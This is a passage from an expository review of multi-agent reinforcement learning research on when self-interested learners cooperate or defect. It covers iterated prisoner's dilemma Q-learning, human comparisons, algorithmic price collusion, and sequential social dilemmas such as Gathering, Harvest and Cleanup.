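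Learners that start with random moves begin well inside this basin. A partner that cooperates half the time regardless of what happened in the last round isn't reciprocating at all. To see how much reciprocity an agent needs to meet, let d be the amount by which its cooperation raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round. For tit-for-tat d is 1, and for random play it is 0. Cooperating costs 1 point now and is worth 3γd in the next round, so it pays only if

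d > 1/(3γ)

At γ = 0.6, d has to be above 0.56. An agent facing random moves therefore learns to defect after every outcome, and so does its partner, which is learning from equally random moves. By the time their behaviour is regular enough to respond to, neither agent reciprocates cooperation.

Exploration also makes cooperation harder to learn. If a tit-for-tat player makes a random move with probability ε, its d falls to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 this hardly matters. With ε = 0.5, which isn't unusual early in training, d is 0.5, and even a partner that has learned tit-for-tat isn't worth cooperating with at γ = 0.6. But an agent that doesn't explore may never find out that its partner would return cooperation.

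An independent learner also has no way to value its influence on what its partner learns. It loses a point each time it cooperates with a partner that still defects, and if the partner eventually learned to respond, the agent wouldn't connect the benefit with its earlier cooperation. Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, argue that this traps Q-learners in defection. They extend the argument to agents that learn to predict their partner's next move. Better predictions don't help if the agent still treats the partner's strategy as given, since defection is the best reply to a partner that currently defects.

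An agent can get stuck even when its partner's strategy is fixed, if it can't see what the partner is responding to. Compte paired a memoryless Q-learner with a program that works like a slow tit-for-tat. Each round, the program has a 5 percent chance of turning hostile if the agent defects and a 1 percent chance if it cooperates. Once hostile, it has a 5 percent chance of relenting, but only in rounds where the agent cooperates. In one version of the game, always cooperating would earn about 1.58 points a round. When the program started out hostile, the Q-learner averaged between 0.88 and 1.05 at every combination of learning rate and exploration that Compte reports. During hostile spells, cooperation earned less than defection, and the agent rarely kept cooperating long enough for the program to relent.

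### Two Q-learners in one game

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports an early test of Q-learners with memory. Its results were more mixed than later papers suggest when they cite it for the claim that independent learners defect. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the final report on the project behind the study, describes the experiments in some detail.

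The payoffs were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which are Axelrod's divided by ten. The researchers ran 100 games for each pairing. Each game lasted 300,000 rounds without a restart, usually with γ = 0.95, and they recorded the last 100 rounds. Some agents kept their estimates in a table with an entry for each possible history of the last one, two or three rounds. Others used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from round to round and could in principle use the whole history of the game.

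Sandholm and Crites first paired the agents with tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always defect if γ is below 1/4, to alternate between defection and cooperation if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate if γ is higher. They tested a table learner at γ values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and it learned the best reply in all 100 games at every setting. The networks also learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat at γ = 0.95, but they took tens of thousands of rounds, while the tables took thousands. Q-learning can therefore learn to cooperate when the partner reciprocates from the first round and never changes its strategy.

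When both players were learning, clear cooperation was rare, despite the high discount factor. Later summaries keep only this finding, but the type of learner also made a large difference. Two table learners together earned much more than any pair that included a network. Sometimes they fell into a lopsided cycle in which both cooperated in one round and only one did in the next. On the 4, 3, 1, 0 scale, that would give one player an average of 3.5 points and the other 1.5, so even the lower-scoring player would do better than under mutual defection. Two networks played uncooperatively and earned equal amounts. When a table learner played a network, play was also uncooperative, and any lopsided cycle favoured the table learner.

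The exploration schedule probably explains part of this difference. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a "temperature" that started at 5 and was multiplied by 0.999 each round. At a temperature of 5, differences between the estimates hardly affect the choice, so the agents began by choosing almost at random. They stopped exploring when the temperature fell below 0.01, after about 6,200 rounds, or 2 percent of the game. The networks had needed far longer than that to learn even against tit-for-tat, and Barto suggests they may have needed a longer exploration phase. Raising their learning rate from 0.2 to 1 made pairs of networks more cooperative.

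Sandholm and Crites also tried a slower schedule, with a factor of 0.9999, that extended exploration to about 62,000 rounds. It tended to produce significantly more cooperation and a wider variety of partly cooperative cycles. They then tested agents that didn't explore, which were liable to be exploited by agents that did. If neither agent explored, the outcome depended on the random starting estimates, and the pair often cooperated.

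When one agent had a longer memory than its partner, it scored slightly better, but the pair cooperated less. This is consistent with both the statement in the paper's abstract that agents with longer histories "fared best" and Barto's report that cooperation was clearly highest when both agents remembered only the last round.

The claim that learners defect therefore fits the network results fairly well but the table results poorly. The study does not cover policy-gradient methods, but later experiments found that independent policy-gradient learners usually defect too. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) have since proved, in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that Q-learners that remember the last round can end up cooperating under broad conditions.

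### How people differ from simple learners

People who play the same partner for long enough often move toward cooperation instead. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes a 1960s experiment by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in which pairs played 300 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each player received 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −10 for being exploited. The slope for a memoryless learner in this game is −9, because cooperating earns 9 points less than defecting whatever the partner does, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player only 2 points. Even so, cooperation rose from about 30 percent in rounds 51 to 100 to more than 50 percent in the last 50 rounds.

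Erev and Roth discuss "foresight-free" learning models, in which a player favours whichever action has had the best payoffs so far. These models predict that cooperation will fall. A replication by H. Danieli suggests that they leave out the effect of playing repeatedly with the same partner. Danieli divided participants into groups of four. When participants stayed in fixed pairs, 65 percent of choices in the last 50 rounds were cooperative, compared with 15 percent when the groups formed new pairs at random after every round.

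The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same, so the difference comes from how the players were matched. In a fixed pair, people can repay cooperation and teach a partner that defection has consequences. When players are constantly re-matched, the person who benefits from a cooperative move is usually not the next partner, and the simple models describe behaviour much better. Erev and Roth attribute this partly to the larger number of players, but add that cooperation can develop even in a large group if pairings stay fixed for a few rounds.

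Slower learning can raise or lower cooperation. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random noise to people's payoffs but let them see exactly what their partners had done. In the repeated game, noise made participants substantially worse at learning to cooperate. When they played a single round with each of a series of opponents, noise increased cooperation because people were slower to learn to defect.

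Giving artificial learners a memory doesn't make them cooperate as much as people do. Schaefer's correlations indicate that learners and people respond to some of the same incentives, but they can still cooperate at very different rates. Kasberger and colleagues compared people with Q-learners that remembered the last round, using twelve combinations of discount factor and reward for mutual cooperation. With the standard settings, people cooperated more in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

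The gap between people and Q-learners was widest at γ = 0.75 with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, where people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and Q-learners 0.35 percent. Under those conditions, reciprocating has a higher expected payoff than defecting if the chance of meeting a reciprocating partner is above about 27 percent, which is a low threshold.

Kasberger and colleagues then gave the Q-learners far more exploration, so that random moves alone would test each action in each state about 1,000 times instead of 20. The learners now cooperated more than people when γ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48, though by less than four percentage points. In several conditions less favourable to cooperation, they cooperated less than before. At γ = 0.95 with a reward of 32, the gap by which they trailed people grew from 14 percentage points to 44. The researchers suggest that people do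 better in difficult conditions because they have a lifetime of practice at cooperating and can infer what a partner intends, whereas the algorithms start with no prior experience.

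## When do self-interested learners cooperate without being told to?

Two Q-learners that begin with random moves soon learn to defect. But their estimates keep changing as they play, and those changes can move the pair from mutual defection to a cooperative equilibrium, if one exists.

### Where two learners can settle

Usui and Ueda found three strategies that a Q-learner that remembers one round would keep if its partner used the same strategy. The table gives the correct Q-values for each at γ = 0.6, calculated from their formulas with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

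| Strategy, played by both | Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Same moves | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Different moves | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Grim trigger | Both cooperated | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Grim trigger | Anything else | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Always defect | Anything | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose that two win-stay, lose-shift players both cooperated in the last round. If they carry on, each earns 3 points in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. A player who defects once earns 4 now, 1 in the punishment round and 3 in every round after that:

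4 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.3

Cooperating is better by only 0.2 points, so a small error in a learner's estimates can make defecting look better. When both learners always defect, defecting is better by a full point, whatever happened in the last round.

Tit-for-tat isn't in the table because a learner that faces it doesn't learn to copy it. In Usui and Ueda's model, one player learns the best reply while the other's strategy stays fixed, and then they switch roles. At γ = 0.6, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate after every outcome. The partner then learns to always defect, and the first player's best reply to that is to defect too. A pair that starts from tit-for-tat therefore reaches mutual defection in three steps.

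Usui and Ueda also ran simulations with the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0. Against a win-stay, lose-shift partner, a Q-learner adopted the same strategy at γ = 0.9 and always defected at γ = 0.2, as the theory predicts. Against a grim-trigger partner at γ = 0.2, it should also have learned to defect, but it learned grim trigger instead. It could exploit this partner only once before the partner defected forever, and one good result barely changed its estimate of the value of defecting. When the partner made mistakes in 1 percent of its moves, the learner had more chances to exploit it and learned to always defect. So a learner may cooperate because it has too little experience of defecting.

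### From defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if their starting estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than the rewards justify. In their model an agent plays against a copy of itself, and both players share one table of estimates. The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration. Here is an example that meets its conditions at γ = 0.6:

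| Action | Starting estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after mutual defection | 3.5 | Between 2.5 and 4.375 |
| Defect after mutual defection | 5 | Below the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation |
| Cooperate after mutual cooperation | 6 | Between 4.375 and 7.5 |
| Defect after mutual cooperation | 7 | None, except that it starts above the estimate for cooperating |

The players start by defecting after every outcome. They earn 1 point a round, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 2.5, the value of permanent mutual defection. Their estimate for cooperating stays at 3.5 because neither player tries it. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate for defecting falls below 3.5 after 23 rounds, and both players cooperate.

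After mutual cooperation, they still rate defecting above cooperating, by 7 to 6, so they both defect in the next round. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a strategy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Each time they both defect after mutual cooperation, they each earn only 1 point, which lowers their estimate for defecting in that situation. After eight rounds of alternation, that estimate has fallen to about 5.8, below the 6 for cooperating.

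The players now also cooperate after mutual cooperation, which completes the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. They earn 3 points in every round, and their estimate of the value of cooperating rises from 6 towards 7.5, so they have no reason to switch back to defecting.

The conditions rule out several ways the players could fail to settle on cooperation. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started below 2.5, the players would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 4.375, they would keep alternating, because the estimate for defecting never falls below 4.375. If it started above 7.5, it would fall once they cooperated and could drop back below the estimate for defecting.

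Optimistic estimates can arise without a designer choosing them. A partner that moves at random sometimes cooperates, so an agent that learns against it will value defecting at 6.25 and cooperating at 5.25. The agent therefore defects, but both estimates are far above the 2.5 that mutual defection will bring. Bertrand and colleagues tried this with a small neural network, training it against a random player for 500 iterations and then against itself, while the chance of taking the lower-rated action fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. The network began by always defecting and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

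The shared table is a much stronger assumption. Without exploration, two players who share their estimates and start from mutual defection make the same move in every round. Neither ever earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator or 0 by cooperating against a defector, so they never experience the temptation that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If they had separate tables and one started cooperating a round before the other, it would earn 0 in that round.

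Bertrand and colleagues call this the major limitation of their analysis. The proof doesn't cover the case they cite from simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, in which separate learners kept switching between strategies but still cooperated "most of the time".

Exploration also weakens the guarantee. If the exploration and learning rates are low enough, the pair will probably reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift, but with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, lose-shift earns an average of only 2 points a round. In the simulations, low rates usually led to cooperation, but no pair cooperated at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2. The simulated game was also a milder dilemma, because exploiting a cooperator gained a player only one eighth as much as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, compared with half as much under the payoffs above.

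### How long cooperation lasts

In many experiments, exploration fades to nothing and the learners settle on one strategy. A program in real use may have to keep exploring because its environment can change. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore kept both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant. Each agent has its own Q-table and remembers one round. Because the agents never settle for good, they measured the share of time a pair spends in cooperative strategies, rather than whether it ends up cooperating.

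An agent changes its strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates. This is most likely where the estimates are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer compared the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under always defect. Without exploration, these gaps are:

- Win-stay, lose-shift: γ(R − P) − (T − R)
- Always defect: P − S

Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap, and should therefore be more stable, when

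γ > [(T − R) + (P − S)] / (R − P)

The top of the fraction is greed plus fear, and the bottom is the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Exploration at rate ε raises the threshold to

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, greed and fear are both 1 and R − P is 2, so γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The formula therefore predicts that these agents will defect most of the time, however patient they are. Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium when γ is above 1/2, but at γ = 0.6 its smallest gap is only 0.2, compared with 1 for always defect. In the milder game that Bertrand and colleagues simulated, the threshold without exploration is 0.25. The same type of learner can thus cooperate most of the time in one prisoner's dilemma and defect most of the time in another, even if both games have a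 cooperative equilibrium.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten different sets of starting estimates. They used learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 because, at these rates, the starting estimates generally stopped affecting the results within that time. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem requires agents to start out optimistic, but this initial optimism makes little difference in the long run if agents never stop exploring.

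They judged the predictions by macro F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and at most 0.5 for a rule that always predicts the same outcome. Most scores were between 0.85 and 0.95. The score was highest, at about 0.95, for predicting whether mutual defection would take up at least half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether mutual cooperation would.

The difference arises because, even on the cooperative side of the boundary, one agent still exploits the other in many rounds, with each doing so about equally often. Defection stops dominating at the boundary, but steady cooperation may require more favourable conditions. Grim trigger, which can't recover from a single exploratory defection, was almost absent from the simulations.

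### Cooperation without retaliation

Learners without memory can't punish a defection, but they sometimes cooperate anyway. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed an extreme case in which each new payoff completely replaces the old estimate (α = 1) and exploration is very rare. Under Boltzmann exploration, which makes costly experiments rarer, they proved that the pair ends up cooperating if

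R − P > 2(P − S)

Mutual defection ends only if both players try cooperating in the same round, and each expects to lose P − S by doing so. Mutual cooperation ends if either player defects, but each expects to lose R − P by defecting, because it last defected in a round when both did and so values defection at P. The pair settles on whichever outcome is less likely to end by chance. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides of the condition are equal and the players cooperate a third of the time.

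With ε-greedy exploration, agents experiment just as often when they expect to lose a lot by it, so mutual cooperation loses this protection and the pairs end up defecting.

Waltman and Kaymak then simulated agents that learned more slowly, with exploration that faded over 500,000 rounds. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and ε-greedy exploration, none of 50 pairs were cooperating at the end when the learning rate α was 1, as the theory predicts. But 30 were when α was 0.2, and 48 were when it was 0.05. In a harsher game with payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, no pair cooperated at any learning rate under either kind of exploration.

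Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how slowly changing estimates can sustain cooperation between ε-greedy learners. Suppose both players rate cooperation higher than defection. Occasionally one of them defects while exploring and earns 4, so its estimate for defecting gradually rises until it prefers to defect. Its partner then earns 0 for cooperating and soon defects too. Both now earn 1 point a round, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they defect in almost every round. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they rarely cooperate, so cooperation soon becomes the higher-rated action again and both return to it at about the same time.

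The players therefore alternate between long spells of cooperation and short spells of defection. Neither knows what the other did in the last round, so the defections are not punishment, though the cycle may look like punishment followed by forgiveness. Banchio and Mantegazza call this pattern "spontaneous coupling" because the players' estimates move together even though each explores independently.

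They analysed this in a game where two players each have two dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. In the limit of very small updates, and with both players starting from the same estimates, cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 are a rescaled version of this game with g = 1.5, which gives a limit of about 42 percent. At ε = 0.1, the formula implies that the players prefer cooperation 97 percent of the time.

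This is compatible with Dolgopolov's proof that ε-greedy learners without memory end up defecting, because the two results use different limits. Dolgopolov kept the size of the updates fixed and made exploration ever rarer, while Banchio and Mantegazza kept exploration fixed and made the updates ever smaller. Banchio and Mantegazza's players also need favourable starting estimates to cooperate. Compte points out that in their limit a pair that starts with unfavourable estimates can't recover, because the two players never experiment at the same moment.

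This cooperation depends on the players not knowing what they would have earned by acting differently. If after each round they also updated their estimate for the action they didn't take, using what it would have earned against the partner's actual move, they would find that defecting always earns 1 point more. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners with this information learn to defect, so both earn less than they would without it.

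### When the cooperators are sellers

Cooperation between learners is good for the learners, but it can harm others. Banchio and Mantegazza give the example of two firms with no production costs that each charge either 2 or 0.50. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or equally from both if the prices match. They buy 2.5 units in total if the lower price is 0.50 and 1 unit if it is 2. The firms' profits are:

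| | Other charges 2 | Other charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| **Charge 0.50** | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms, and charging 2 is cooperation. When the firms cooperate, customers pay four times the price and buy less than half as much. Computer scientists usually want agents to learn to cooperate, but when sellers cooperate, economists call it collusion and regulators try to prevent it.

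Automated pricing is already common. Bertrand and colleagues note that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using it by 2015. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites more recent research in which 27 percent of repricing software providers reported that their algorithms were self-learning.

Waltman and Kaymak simulated firms that used Q-learning to choose how much to produce, and the firms learned to cooperate to some extent. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), later drew the most attention to the subject. In its experiment, Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market and could respond to earlier prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut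 its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

There is also evidence from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found, as Bertrand and colleagues recount, that profit margins rose only where several competing stations adopted the tools. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that the margins rose gradually, which is consistent with the algorithms taking time to learn. If the tools had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited even when its competitors didn't use one. But margins don't show whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts or were keeping prices high by other means.

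Researchers disagree about this even in simulations, where they can inspect the algorithms. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that the apparent punishments may be a side effect of the algorithms experimenting less over time. Once they stop, they keep whatever prices they have reached, even if neither has properly tested what it could earn by undercutting the other. The collusion can also be fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes research in which collusive prices gave way to competitive ones when the algorithms met opponents they hadn't trained with.

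*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains that Calvano and colleagues count the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine because the programs respond to price cuts and because the outcome depends on the discount factor, the weight the programs give to future profits. A threat of future punishment should work only if that weight is high enough. Calvano and colleagues regard high prices that result from optimistic starting values as spurious. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem complicates this distinction, because their learners need optimistic starting values to reach win-stay, lose-shift, but that strategy is a true equilibrium in which punishment deters defection.

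In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, agents that never stop exploring still spend most of their time in cooperative strategies when the payoffs are favourable enough, which shows that cooperation doesn't require exploration to fade. This answers part of Abada and Lambin's criticism, but only for a game with two actions. Meylahn and Schäfer add that calling this collusion would also require showing that firms had reason to choose such algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive prices much faster, with each algorithm's strategy a best reply to the other's, but only in some runs.

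Customers pay the same high price whichever explanation is right, and Meylahn and Schäfer think such pricing is most likely legal under current competition law. The explanation matters more for the remedy. If the high prices come from spontaneous coupling, telling each algorithm what its other possible prices would have earned should restore competition. That may not work on algorithms that have learned to retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.6, a learner with more accurate estimates would still find that continuing to cooperate is worth more (7.5) than defecting (7.3).

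## How does defection emerge when agents must learn whole courses of behaviour?

The learners described so far choose between two ready-made actions, "cooperate" and "defect". But a fishing crew overfishes or holds back through a long series of decisions about where to go and how much to catch, and one course may be harder to learn than the other. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to study this problem. It is a social dilemma spread over time, in which cooperation and defection are whole policies.

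### A payoff table made from policies

Formally, a sequential social dilemma consists of a game with many states, a set of policies that count as cooperation and a separate set that count as defection. Take a policy C from the cooperative set and a policy D from the defecting set. Let V(C, D) be the discounted reward that an agent following C can expect from a given starting state when its partner follows D. The four payoffs are then

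R = V(C, C), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D), S = V(C, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the social dilemma inequalities from at least one starting state.

Cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to decide which agents count as cooperators and which as defectors. They might measure how often each agent attacks its rival, then classify agents below one threshold as cooperators and agents above a higher one as defectors. Agents in between are neither.

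These games are too complicated to work out the payoffs on paper, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them. They trained some agents in conditions that produced peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that produced aggressive behaviour. They then paired the two kinds in every combination and averaged the rewards until the figures settled. For example, two peaceful agents might collect 300 apples each and two aggressive agents 100 each, while in a mixed pair the aggressive agent might collect 400 and the peaceful one none. These payoffs would be those of the usual prisoner's dilemma, multiplied by 100.

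A table like this represents the agents as if each had picked a finished policy at the start. It leaves out how hard each policy was to learn, which turned out to matter.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, the game described earlier, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. An agent that takes two hits is out of the game for a set number of steps.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

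According to DeepMind's own account of the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, the agents learned to coexist peacefully when there were enough apples. Some summaries therefore overstate the result by saying that the agents simply converged to defection.

In some settings, the estimated payoffs didn't form a social dilemma, but where they did, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent does better by attacking a peaceful rival because it then has all the apples to itself. It also does better by attacking an aggressive rival, because two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires gets none.

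In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting one prey. When either touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward, which is higher if both wolves are within it. Defecting means hunting alone. The wolves hunted together more when the team reward was larger or the capture radius wider. Some wolves met first and then chased the prey together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

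### Network size and patience

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |

They explain the effect of network size by arguing that a larger network makes difficult behaviour easier to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder than cooperation because hitting a moving rival takes skill, while an agent can collect apples and mostly ignore the others. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate.

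This interpretation rests on a comparison between two network sizes, and Leibo and colleagues didn't test it separately. But payoffs alone can't explain the result, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and a theory based only on payoffs would predict the same effect in each. More capable agents can therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour is harder.

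More surprisingly, agents with a higher discount factor, meaning they valued the future more, defected more readily in both games, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience makes cooperation easier to sustain.

In Gathering, the likely reason is that an attack costs something now and pays later, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains at once and may suffer later. Suppose that an agent gives up one apple to go after its rival. Ten steps later it succeeds, and for the next 25 steps it collects an extra 0.2 apples per step. The extra apples are worth

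0.2 × γ¹⁰(1 − γ²⁵)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 this comes to about 4.0, far more than the apple the agent gave up. With γ = 0.9 it is about 0.65, so the attack isn't worthwhile. When apples grew back very quickly, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't have collected the extra apples.

Patience also couldn't support cooperation as it can in the repeated game, because these agents chose each action from their current view of the map and had no memory of previous steps. They could react to a rival in sight, but they couldn't spare or punish it based on its earlier behaviour, so they couldn't use strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The result is consistent with the folk theorem, which assumes that players can respond to the past.

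A lack of memory explains why patience didn't help, but not why patience made things worse. In Gathering, the delayed benefit of an attack can explain this. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation for Wolfpack, where a lone wolf gets its reward as soon as it catches the prey.

Agents that can respond to a partner's behaviour do better. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that estimate how cooperative their partner is and choose a policy accordingly. They cooperated with cooperative partners and avoided being exploited by others. But the researchers built in much of this reciprocity by preparing policies with different degrees of cooperation and training a separate network to judge the partner.

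Greater patience also makes some language-model agents cooperate more, as expected. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested agents that can gossip about one another in a donation game, where a player decides whether to give up some payoff so that another player gains a larger amount. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99.

### Groups that share a resource

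With many agents, a full payoff table becomes unwieldy. Researchers instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which shows what one agent earns by cooperating or defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. Greed means that defecting earns the agent more than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it earns more when few do.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a commons game, in which agents harvest apples from a shared stock they can exhaust. Apples grow back faster when others remain nearby. At each step, an apple has a 10 percent chance of regrowing in an empty spot if more than four apples remain close by, a 1 percent chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent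 for 25 steps.

A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, but groups learned much less directly. For about 900 episodes, they gathered apples without exhausting them and gradually stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring no benefit. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At their lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

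The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. Agents had learned that when apples were scarce, they could get more by firing at a rival to remove it. As they fired more often, fewer agents were harvesting at any one time, so the apples could regrow. The group's total harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of sustainability to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

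Attacking other agents can therefore harm the group in one game and help it in another. In Gathering, attacks usually left the pair worse off. In the commons game, they protected the apples, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. Even so, the agents had an incentive to attack more than was good for the group. Late in training, an aggressive policy earned an individual more reward whatever the others did, but the group would have earned the most if seven members had not been aggressive.

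Exclusion also produced inequality. When only one agent in twelve could fire, it took over a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the remaining map. When all twelve could fire, rewards were more unequal on maps whose walled areas had a single entrance, because those areas were easier to guard. On one map with an especially fertile area, the first agent to learn this kept its advantage.

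### Cleanup, Harvest and inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two five-player games that later researchers have often adopted. Harvest is a version of the commons game, in which agents need to limit how much they harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clear waste from a river some distance from the apple field. Cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from collecting apples. The river starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, so if nobody cleans, nobody earns anything. In both games, an agent can spend 1 point to fine another agent 50.

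Ordinary policy-gradient learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then gave some agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that economists had used to explain human behaviour. An agent's utility becomes

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

The α term is called "envy" and the β term "guilt", though both are penalties in a formula. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator creates a gap of 4 points, so the exploiter's utility is 4 − 4β and the exploited player's is −4α. If β is above 1/4, exploiting a cooperator yields less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, so greed disappears. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector is no better than before. Two players with β above 1/4 are therefore in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both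 equilibria.

Agents in the longer games earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two cleaned regularly and the group earned much more. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, since this produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, envy had the larger effect, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined those who took too much, and they learned to take less, but the fines used up a large part of the group's reward.

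The penalties for inequality helped partly because they arrived at about the same time as the overharvesting. An agent that overharvests gets its apples at once, while the damage appears much later and is hard to trace to any one action. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Agents with guilt are easy to exploit, and guilt sustained cooperation only when a large part of the group had it. This would be a serious problem if the agents had different owners, since each owner could gain by leaving guilt out of its own agents.

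### Are agents with altered rewards still self-interested?

Inequity-averse agents aren't self-interested in the narrow sense, because what others earn affects what they learn to do. If we called them self-interested because guilt and envy are part of the reward they maximise, we would have to say the same of an agent that cared only about others. Changing the rewards also creates a different game, as the Stag Hunt example shows, so success in that game isn't evidence that self-interested learners can solve the original dilemma.

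Self-interest can also vary in degree. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that gave part of every reward to the others. Suppose an agent values a point earned by another agent at w times a point of its own. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w, and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w, and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is better in both cases if w is above 1/3.

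The longer games needed different amounts of sharing. These are the average returns:

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |

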